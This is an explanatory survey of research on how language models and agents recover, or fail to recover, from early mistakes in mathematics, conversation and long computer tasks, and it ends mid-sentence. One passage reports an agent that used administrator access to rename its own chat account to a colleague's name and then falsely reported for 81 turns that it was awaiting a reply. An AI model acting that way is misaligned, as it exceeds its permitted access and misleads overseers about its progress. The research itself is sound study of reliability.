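# Why language models struggle to recover from an early mistake, and whether training can teach them to

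## What does it mean for a model to fail after one early mistake?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by making that prediction repeatedly. If an early part of the answer is wrong, the rest often goes wrong too, even on problems the model solves when it starts well. Recovering from such a mistake is called error recovery, or self-correction. Researchers study it in mathematics, in conversation, and in systems that carry out long tasks on a computer.

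Long multiplication shows how one early mistake can spoil an answer. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, one multiplies 1,234 by 8, 70, 600 and 5,000 and adds up the results. The first two products, 9,872 and 86,380, add up to 96,252. Adding 740,400 gives 836,652, and adding 6,170,000 gives the right answer, 7,006,652. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a carrying error that turns the first sum into 106,252. Even if every later sum is correct, the answer will then be 7,016,652, which is 10,000 too high. The remaining steps are no harder than before, and whoever can do the first addition correctly from a clean start can also correct the mistake by looking back at that line and redoing the sum.

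A mistake like this persists because of how models write. A model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and bases each one on its whole context, which is all the text so far, including its own output. Once the model has written "106,252", that number is part of the context, just as the question is, and the next line builds on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes, in terms of probabilities, that every token after an error depends on a corrupted beginning, which pulls the model's predictions away from those that a correct beginning would have produced. A model ordinarily can't erase an error, so it can only correct it by writing more, such as a line stating that the sum was wrong and giving the right one.

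To do that, a model needs room to write out its working before it answers. This step-by-step working is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of thought, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for the good ones.

An agent is a model that acts in steps, through tools or a computer, and sees the result of each action. A run is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's thoughts, actions and results. An agent's mistake can also change things outside the text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account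 "Alex Turner" and then sent its question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. It never reached the code, and the account kept its false name.

### Avoiding, recognising and repairing

Avoiding an error, recognising it and repairing it are separate abilities, and a model may have one without the others. First-try success, the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt from a clean start, doesn't distinguish between them, because a successful attempt may include errors that the model fixed.

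Llama 4 Maverick made frequent errors in a tool-use test by *Prefix Executability* (2026), but it usually recovered from them. It took at least one invalid step in 190 of its 200 runs and still succeeded in 138 of those. The other 10 runs all succeeded. It probably helps that a tool rejects an invalid request outright, whereas a model doing arithmetic gets no error message when it carries a digit wrongly. If an agent tries to delete a contact without the contact's identifier, for example, the request fails and the agent can look the identifier up.

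Recognition means that the model shows, in words or by a targeted correction, that something has gone wrong. It does not guarantee repair. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to flag its mistakes in multiplication and then correct them. When given errors that a sister model had made unprompted, it flagged 78% of them and corrected 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it wrote the same wrong line again.

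A model may fix an error too late to complete the task correctly. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) examined two models on financial spreadsheet tasks in which they had hit at least one error. MiniMax M2.5 fixed an error in 47% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%, but MiniMax completed only 9% of these tasks correctly, compared with 45% for Opus. "Recovery" can therefore mean either repairing a particular error or solving the task after a mistake, and a model's success rate on one is a poor guide to its success rate on the other.

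For whole tasks the natural measure is the recovery gap. Call an early mistaken step that stays in the context, or in the state of the task, a wrong start. Then, on the same set of tasks,

recovery gap = success from a clean start − success after a wrong start.

A model that solves 80% of a set of problems from a clean start and 50% after a wrong start has a gap of 30 percentage points. On a pure reasoning problem, the gap could in principle be close to zero, because the question is still in the context and the model could ignore its mistaken reasoning and start again, though it would have to write more. An agent may not have that option, because starting again doesn't undo actions such as sending a message.

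### The arithmetic of one mistake

Suppose a task takes t steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any single error makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^t. At p = 0.99, the model completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the length of task that a model can complete at a target success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and solving for t gives ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that small gains in step accuracy produce large gains in task length. For a 50% success rate, the length is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 steps at p = 0.999.

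Now suppose the model catches and fixes a share r of its errors before they do any damage. A step then ends correctly if the model got it right at first or fixed its error, so the effective accuracy is p + (1 − p)r, which equals 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

| Share of errors repaired (r), at p = 0.99 | Effective step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps |
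| 0.5 | 0.995 | 61% | 139 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps |

Repairing half of a model's errors improves its success rate exactly as much as halving the number it makes, which is useful if repair is easier to teach than accuracy. But this also makes the two hard to measure separately, because success rates alone only let us infer the product (1 − p)(1 − r), the rate of unrepaired errors. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy. If the model repaired none of its errors, that implies about one error in 10,000 steps. The accuracy would be the same if it made one error in 1,000 steps and repaired nine-tenths of them during its working.

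In this version, the model gets one chance to repair each error, immediately after making it, and its chance of success still shrinks towards zero as tasks grow. That need not happen if the model can also repair errors at later steps. *Faith and Fate* (2023) analyses a case in which the model makes an error with probability ε at each step and, once wrong, returns to the right track with probability at most c at each later step. As tasks grow, the chance of being right at the end approaches a limit of at most c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.05, that upper bound is 83%.

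Real tasks probably fall somewhere in between, since some damage is permanent. Wang and colleagues sketch a model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. A 25% chance per step of returning to the clean state raises that to about 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but faster recovery helps because a run that spends fewer steps contaminated has fewer chances to fail permanently.

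### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the first formula is a 2023 argument by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta. In a later version of his slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially with length. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

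The algebra is right, but it works as a forecast only if r = 0 and errors are independent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) adds a third condition, that e is the same at every position. LeCun acknowledged on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that independence is "a very strong assumption".

The weakest condition seems to be r = 0. A forum reply, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, points out that a model writing out its working can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up right, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise. This shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead disputes the constant error rate. If only a few tokens in a text carry a real risk of error, the exponent that matters is the number of those tokens, which may be far smaller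 than n. Neither reply shows that r is high, but together they show that LeCun's conclusion depends on quantities that have to be measured, most importantly r.

The assumption that errors are independent also fails, though the evidence is easy to misread. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counted errors in reasoning traces where models had to keep track of a changing state. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. These two figures can't establish that one mistake makes the next more likely, because a mix of easy and hard problems could produce a similar gap. Suppose four-fifths of the problems are easy, with a 1% chance of error at every step, one-fifth are hard, with a 12% chance, and no mistake influences another. Pooling all the steps gives an error rate of 3.0% after a correct step and about 9% after a wrong one, because a problem that has produced an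 error is probably one of the hard ones. Mistakes may still raise the risk of later ones, since Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they planted errors in models' histories.

### Wrong starts and hard tasks

Most of the evidence on recovery has the same problem. Natural errors, the ones models make by themselves, occur mostly on hard tasks, which models fail more often anyway. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents finished the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, and in 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Some of that difference must come from recovery itself and some from easy tasks having errors that are easy to fix, but the comparison cannot separate the two. Careful labelling does not solve this either. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people read runs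 of 20 to 200 steps and marked the first mistake in each, which shows where the trouble began but not what would have happened without that mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that predictions of failure from the early part of a run look good across a mixed set of tasks but are close to chance among runs of the same task.

One way to avoid this problem is error injection, which means deliberately placing a mistake in the model's context. The experimenter chooses which tasks get a mistake, so the choice no longer depends on how hard the task is. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a correct piece of working and shifted the answer inside it by 1 or 10.

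A planted mistake may not resemble the model's own. Wu and colleagues tried to make theirs realistic. In multiplication, their error generator reproduced at least 95% of the exact mistakes that the models made, given 10,000 tries at each. Even so, learning to recognise planted errors did not carry over to natural ones in most cases. In their Sudoku task, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after training on planted errors, recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. Whatever made the model likely to make a mistake presumably also makes that mistake look right on rereading. If so, tests with planted errors will tend to overestimate how well a model recognises its own.

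The best control is a fresh start on the same task. The model continues from the wrong step many times and starts again from the question alone many times, and the results are compared. Liao and colleagues' paper shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In one test, they grouped questions by difficulty and compared attempts with right and wrong first steps. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was about 40 points less accurate after a wrong one. In another test, they gave eight open models a faulty first step and compared the results with fresh starts on the same questions. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The two tests used different questions and mostly different models, so they don't estimate the same quantity. The fresh-start test was also biased, because it kept only first steps from which two smaller DeepSeek models had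 failed to recover. Still, only the fresh-start figures are recovery gaps in the sense defined above.

A fresh start can also serve as the control for natural errors. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from every cut. It compared the success rate from each cut with the rate from the question alone. In the attempts it plots, the success rate stays high for the early cuts and then drops sharply. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used a similar method on 60 runs by coding agents, on tasks that the agent solved between 25% and 75% of the time from a clean start. Nine of the runs were lost within the first five steps, and another nine were lost only at the last step.

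The comparison takes more care with agents, because the files, accounts and messages have to be in the same state each time. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) pairs runs from an identical task state and changes only what the agent sees, by showing it outdated information or none. It then compares a run that attempts recovery with one that continues without attempting it. Without a comparison like this, there is reason to doubt claims that an error is "unrecoverable". *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the term for an error from which the agent did not recover in the runs observed, and acknowledges that another attempt from the same point might have gone differently.

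## How much does a wrong start lower accuracy in reasoning and conversation?

Liao and colleagues measured in three ways how much a wrong first step lowers accuracy on competition mathematics, and found drops of zero to 66 percentage points.

### The first step of a chain of thought

A chain of thought doesn't come divided into steps, so the researchers split it at the word "Alternatively", which reasoning models often write when they switch to another approach. Everything before the first "Alternatively" counted as the first step. Two small open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, attempted 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition, 64 times each. To judge a first step, the researchers ended the model's reasoning right after it and made the model answer. The step counted as right if the answer was right.

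By this test, the first step predicts the outcome fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60 between a right first step and a right final answer. The DeepSeek model's accuracy was 40 points lower on average after a wrong first step. The gap was 43 points on problems it solved at most a third of the time, and 33 points on problems it solved more than two-thirds of the time. Because the gap appears at every level of difficulty, difficulty can't explain all of it. It could still explain some, since problems with success rates of 5% and 30% fall into the same group. The test also counts a sound but unfinished first step as wrong, because a model that must answer halfway through a good approach will often guess.

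In the second measurement, the test with shifted answers, each new chain of thought began with the closing summary of a correct solution. The summary either kept its correct result or was altered to give a wrong one, such as 100 + 13 = 103. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct result to 28.5% with the wrong one, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

The error causes this fall, since nothing else differs between the two versions. But the higher figures come from models that had just read a complete and correct solution, not from models starting fresh, so the difference overstates how much a wrong start lowers accuracy. After the wrong result, the DeepSeek model wrote about 1,100 more tokens and Qwen3-8B about 8,100. Qwen3-8B corrected more of the wrong solutions, but it also ended up wrong in 29% of the cases where the solution it had read was right, so rechecking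 readily seems to lower accuracy when there is nothing to fix.

The third measurement comes from LaBoR, the benchmark behind the fresh-start figures given earlier. To build it, Liao and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write up to eight first steps for each of 100 competition problems, 667 steps in all. They dropped the steps from which the model could already give the right answer and those that proved too easy to recover from, then kept one per problem, which left 53. In one geometry problem, a point D lies between E and C, and the faulty step finds the length of EC by subtracting DE from CD when it should add them.

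With 53 problems, each one is worth 1.9 points, so the losses of 3.7 to 11.4 points amount to two to six problems, which makes the models hard to rank. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost 3.7 points, while two models that other groups had trained further from it lost about 9.5. The extra training might have made them more sensitive to a wrong start, but the difference is only three problems. The losses are also small partly because the problems are hard. The best model solved only 47.2% of them from the question alone, which limits how far its accuracy could fall.

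A first step that predicts the outcome is useful even if it doesn't cause it, because one can abandon a bad attempt early. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model attempt a problem many times and take the most frequent answer. Instead of completing 64 attempts, Liao and colleagues generated only the first 512 tokens of each, scored these openings with a separate model trained to judge steps of mathematical working, and completed the best 16. Across four models and four mathematics and science tests, this used 28% or 29% as many tokens, and average accuracy was within about one point of the full 64 attempts or slightly above it. Any cut from 64 attempts to 16 would save about as many tokens, but the scores also helped accuracy on the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the selected attempts did better than ordinary sampling. Openings of 256 tokens were too short to judge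 well. The method avoids wrong starts but doesn't change the model's ability to recover from them.

### Planted errors that models fix

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion than Liao and colleagues in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, though their results are in some ways worse. They had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used a separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, to insert an error, and let the original model continue as if the error were its own. The errors included a moved decimal point, division in place of multiplication, and an altered phrase. In one case, the question gave an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong rate, noted that the question said 1.2, and corrected it.

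All seven models sometimes corrected themselves without special training, but five usually didn't. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, ended at around 10%.

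At the other extreme, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found near-perfect recovery in most cases. They tested nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by altering one step of a correct chain of thought and letting the model continue. The alterations included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Larger models recovered better, and early alterations did more harm than late ones.

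Several features of the design favour recovery. All nine models could solve every problem used in the test. The steps before the altered one were usually correct, so a model interrupted halfway through had half of a good solution to work from. The main measure counts a problem as a success if at least five of eight continuations are right, so a drop from eight correct answers to five would not show up. Some of the altered steps may also have been correct. In the paper's example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step was that this result equals 500 plus the original number and is 12 less than nine times the original, which is true.

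Models also needed more reasoning to recover, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen the chain of thought by more than 200%. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning without changing its content, accuracy fell, apparently because the rewording removed phrases such as "wait" that tend to come before a check. Silver and colleagues saw something similar in QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy after a planted error was 66.4% when it had written the opening itself and 24.0% when another model had. Whether a model checks its reasoning seems to depend partly on the style of the preceding text.

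The most recent models in these tests appear in *Fragile Thoughts*. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. In one condition, an equation in the opening had the wrong result. This lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, compared with a correct opening. The average hides a large spread:

| Model | Correct opening | Opening with a wrong sum |
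|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Each figure is based on 100 problems, so the differences among the last four models could be chance, but the difference between them and the small models is too large to be.

Other kinds of interference lowered accuracy less. Switching units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered it by about 9 points, and a remark that the problem's author believed something false lowered it by about 3. Padding the solution with irrelevant facts had almost no effect. A wrong number in the working does far more damage than irrelevant facts, presumably because the next calculation uses the number but not those facts.

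### Why the results differ

Model size and training affect the loss of accuracy in all of these studies, but they don't fully explain it. Llama 3.3 70B lost 53 points in Silver and colleagues' test, while Llama 4 Scout, another ordinary chat model, lost 5 in *Fragile Thoughts*. Both tests used GSM8K and simple errors, and one generation of progress seems unlikely to account for a tenfold difference.

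Where the error appears may be part of the explanation. In Silver and colleagues' test, the model continues its own unfinished text. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the error is in a partial solution that the model has to complete, and some models treated this as someone else's work to check. Gemini 3 Flash reported a typo in "the partial solution", and Mistral Large began by proposing to review it. Liao and colleagues couldn't insert LaBoR's faulty steps into the chain of thought of closed models such as OpenAI's o4-mini, so they put the steps in the request instead. The results no longer matched the pattern among open models. We may therefore learn little about how a model treats an error in its own reasoning from a test that presents the error as part of the question.

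The effect also depends on how easy the error is to notice. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the wrong sums include 9 × 4 = 15 and 40 − 7 = 89, which are easy to catch on rereading. GPT-4o-mini missed a subtler one, 42 + 14 = 54, and carried it through to a final answer that was off by one. The errors in LaBoR's faulty steps are even harder to find, because doing so may require redrawing a geometric figure or reconsidering an approach. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their own study may be artificially easy to detect.

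The measured drop in accuracy also depends on what the wrong start is compared with. Silver and colleagues, like LaBoR, compare it with a clean attempt at the question, which gives a recovery gap. *Fragile Thoughts* and the shifted-answer test compare it with a correct start, which can help the model, so the drop they measure also includes the loss of that help. This probably matters little on GSM8K, since strong models solve nearly all of it anyway. On competition problems, the lost help can account for most of the measured drop.

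### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In conversation, a wrong start is often a guess about something the user hasn't mentioned yet. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the remaining facts one message at a time. The melting comes last in the paper's listing. A model that answers just before the user mentions it will say three hours, which is correct on the facts so far, but the answer with melting included is five.

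GPT-4o-mini played the user in more than 200,000 conversations, and 15 models, including GPT-4o-mini itself, played the assistant. The tasks were code, database queries, commands to software tools, arithmetic, table captions, and document summaries. Every model did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces, with an average relative drop of 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together as a list, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, about as much as the others.

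Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score for an instruction, which is close to the model's best, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, and unreliability rose by 112%.

Four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers. If a model solves one of these tasks in six conversations out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability on that task are both 100. If it instead solves six tasks every time and four tasks never, its average score is the same, but its unreliability is zero. The result therefore means that the failures were scattered over repetitions of the same task. The models could still do most of the tasks in conversation, but not dependably. Even with the randomness in the choice of tokens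 removed as far as the settings allow, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had an unreliability of about 30 points.

Answering too soon seems to be part of the problem. On code and arithmetic, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi think that early answers contain guesses that the model later fails to drop. Program length fits this account. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than those that models wrote from a complete instruction, perhaps because the models patched old code when they should have rewritten it.

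The timing figures are weaker evidence than they look, though. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a correct first answer always came on the last turn. If the analysis measured how far into the conversation the first answer came as a share of the turns that took place, this rule alone would put those successes in the late group.

A better test of the harm done by earlier turns is to repeat the instructions. Laban and Hayashi added a final message that restated everything, and tried this with two models on four of the tasks:

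| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over the conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Same, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Same, with everything so far restated at each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final restatement recovers about half of the loss. A model that reads it still scores 14 to 18 points lower than one that gets all the pieces in one message, even though both have the same information in one place. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers, so the remaining loss is close to a recovery gap in the strict sense. It may even be an underestimate, because the models in conversation had earlier chances to get the answer right.

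Performance doesn't drop when new information leaves earlier answers valid. Laban and Hayashi also had the same two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and found no loss. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas a new condition in a programming task may require a different program.

### Later tests of the same effect

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation. It argues that the loss comes from a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not from a lack of ability. Most of the figures above fit this account, because a model whose best conversations are nearly as good as before evidently hasn't lost the ability. But misunderstanding can't easily explain why models still do worse after the user has restated the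 whole task.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with five models. All of them did worse when the instruction came in pieces: GPT-5.6 Luna by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 by 16.4, GPT-4o by 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 by 21.1 and Qwen3-14B by 22.4. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the older ones. GPT-4o is in both studies, and its loss in the 2025 figures works out at about 28 points, so the newer version of the test is milder. On the newer version, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, an improvement that still leaves the problem far from solved.

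Li and colleagues then asked how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. They replaced each reply with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. Filler as long as the original replies had the same effect, so the gain doesn't come from shortening the conversation.

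This small average combines large gains and large losses. Removing the replies raised scores on software commands by 22 points but lowered scores on code by 13, perhaps because the earlier replies contained usable code. Among tasks with right and wrong answers, removing them turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Deleting all of a model's earlier replies evidently removes useful work along with bad guesses.

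In another experiment, Li and colleagues took conversations where the model had failed a task it could do from a complete instruction, and removed one earlier reply at a time. In 48% of these conversations, removing a single reply led to success in at least one try. This probably overstates how often removal helps, because each conversation got about six tries, one for each earlier reply, and some may have succeeded by luck. When they ran 60 of the most influential edits two more times, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three attempts.

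How often this happens outside experiments is less clear. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to search 150 real conversations for cases where a model relied too heavily on its earlier replies, and found them in roughly 14% of turns. In one, the user moved a story to a new setting and the model confused it with the old setting.

### A wrong answer already on the page

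A model's early guess in a conversation may be reasonable when the model makes it. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler case in which the model sees the whole question from the start, together with a wrong answer. In one version, the user suggests the wrong answer. In the other, the model appears to have already given it, once or several times, and the user repeats the question without objecting.

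On 43 questions about the geometry of shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer seemed to be the model's own and 39% when it came from the user. On programming problems, accuracy fell by 36% after five wrong solutions from the model and 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. The programming figures cover only problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, so they describe tasks that were hard for that model and aren't comparable between models. The similar results for the two sources suggest that an answer in the context influences these models whoever gave it, and that they weren't mainly defending their own work or deferring to the user.

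Accuracy falls further when the wrong answer is repeated. Across three small open models and six multiple-choice tests, it fell by between 10% and 42% after one wrong answer and by between 24% and 62% after five. When the models failed, they usually gave the same wrong answer again. On a test of graduate-level science questions with four options, seven small models chose the planted answer in 65% to 94% of their errors after seeing it five times. The figure would be about 33% if the planted answer had no effect and the models picked evenly among the three wrong options.

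The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the loss in accuracy. A model's accuracy without the planted answer was only weakly related to its accuracy with it, although Nam and colleagues had expected models to resist the planted answer on questions they found easy. Models sometimes gave up answers that they reliably reached without it. Most of the planted answers came without any working, so models had no faulty step to find and needed only to solve the question afresh. Only Gemini had a stated allowance for thinking, of 2,048 tokens, and the loss might well be smaller for models that reason at length before answering.

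### Where the wrong start is the cause

Experiments that added or removed a wrong start without changing the task show that it causes failures. These include the experiments with shifted answers and LaBoR, the errors planted by Silver and colleagues and in *Fragile Thoughts*, and the wrong answers in *Pigeonholing*. In conversation, restating the instructions and editing earlier replies show that what the model has already written can hurt performance, though spreading information over several messages also hurts it separately. The link between a model's first step and its final answer, and the link between early answers in conversation and low scores, are only correlations.

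The same caution applies to the timing of errors. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to mark where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning went wrong on competition problems, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the text. That figure may overstate how early errors occur, because the paper also finds that failed attempts run much longer than successful ones, mostly after the error. An error 3,000 tokens in falls at the 60% mark of a 5,000-token attempt, but at the 15% mark of a 20,000-token one. The figure also excludes errors that the model later repaired, since a step counted as wrong only if it kept the model from the right answer. More than a fifth of the failed attempts could still succeed from the last sound step, so those problems were still within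 the model's ability.

Evidence from natural errors also suggests, but doesn't prove, that reasoning models recover better than ordinary ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the two kinds of model on attempts that contained at least one detected failure. Reasoning models reached the right answer two to three times as often on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading. These comparisons are imperfect because the two kinds of model don't fail on the same problems, and a model that makes mistakes only on the hardest problems will seem bad at recovering. On MathVista and MMMU, two tests of reasoning about images, reasoning models recovered about as often as ordinary ones, and their advantage came from making fewer errors.

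## How often do agents recover from their first mistake in a long task?

Three studies from autumn 2026 followed agents after a mistake in a long task, and their recovery rates range from zero to 72%. The rates differ partly because the agents and tasks differ, and partly because the studies define errors and recoveries differently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counts a recovery when the agent makes a mistake and still solves the whole task. *When to Intervene?* counts each error the agent repairs, whether or not the task then succeeds. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, cut off failed runs at or soon after the error that caused the failure and had the same agent continue from there.

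| Study | Error | Recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* | A decision that is wrong on the evidence the agent has and leads away from a solution | Solving the task | 30.5% of runs with a first mistake |
| *When to Intervene?* | An incorrect state that may lead to failure | Removing the error or the obstacle it created | 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, 32.8% in web tasks |
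| Hu and colleagues | The earliest action that the agent never undid and that cost it the task | Completing the task in at least one of three attempts | At most 25.5%, for the best agent |

### Solving the task after a first mistake

The 30.5% figure comes from 2,518 runs: 1,851 at a command line, 565 in software engineering and 102 in the analysis of biological data. The paper calls the command-line tasks "computer use", though the agents typed commands rather than clicking. All but the biology runs come from 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements.

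Annotators counted a step as an error only if it led away from every path that could still solve the task. They allowed for a later step to offset the mistake, although the definition, taken literally, would rule out recovery. This definition probably excluded many small slips that the agent fixed immediately, so the recovery rate describes fairly serious mistakes.

The paper's counts sort the runs into four groups:

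| | Solved | Failed | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators marked a first mistake | 343 | 779 | 31% |
| Annotators marked no mistake | 808 | 588 | 58% |

About 43% of the failed runs are in the bottom row. In these runs, failure builds up over several weak decisions with no single turning point, so a method for catching the first mistake would have nothing definite to catch. This limits how many failures on long tasks can be attributed to poor recovery.

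The recovery rate also varied widely by kind of task. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks and 19% of the command-line tasks. About three-quarters of the runs with a mistake were command-line tasks, so the overall rate is closer to the lower figure. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 45%.

The paper attributes the difference to feedback. A software agent can run the project's tests, which reveal mistakes its own reasoning missed and confirm when they are fixed. Command-line tasks often have no such check. This explanation is plausible, but the command-line tasks were also harder. The paper's figures imply that when annotators marked no mistake, agents solved about 77% of the software tasks and 51% of the command-line tasks.

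Runs with a marked mistake succeed less often than runs without one, at 72% versus 77% in software tasks and 19% versus 51% in command-line tasks. These differences of about 5 and 32 points aren't strictly recovery gaps, because the runs with and without a mistake are on different tasks. If mistakes in software occur mostly on harder tasks, they probably lower the success rate by less than 5 points.

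The paper describes a three-part "failure signature" in which the agent doesn't recover, never notices the mistake and carries on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, read the agents' reasoning to check for the last two. In 38.5% of the runs, it found no sign that the agent had noticed the mistake. In 72.6%, the agent carried on, a category that includes making new mistakes, repeating the same action, declaring the task finished and never checking the work.

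The full signature is a fairly uncommon way of failing, with all three parts occurring together in only 13.7% of the runs with a first mistake. If the parts were independent, they would occur together in about 19% of those runs (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). The rate seems to be lower because the agents that overlooked their mistakes were mostly working on software tasks, where agents usually recovered anyway. At the command line, agents usually noticed that something was wrong and still failed. Within each of these two kinds of task, agents that noticed the mistake recovered at most two percentage points more often than those that didn't. The paper calls its findings on recovery and noticing directional.

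### How long a streak of wrong steps lasts

The annotators also labelled the individual steps of the software and command-line runs. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the command-line runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Wrong steps evidently come in clusters.

Suppose that the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. A software agent that has just taken a wrong step then takes a correct one next with probability 1 − 0.404 = 0.596. A streak of wrong steps therefore lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps, on average. The long-run share of wrong steps, w, has to satisfy

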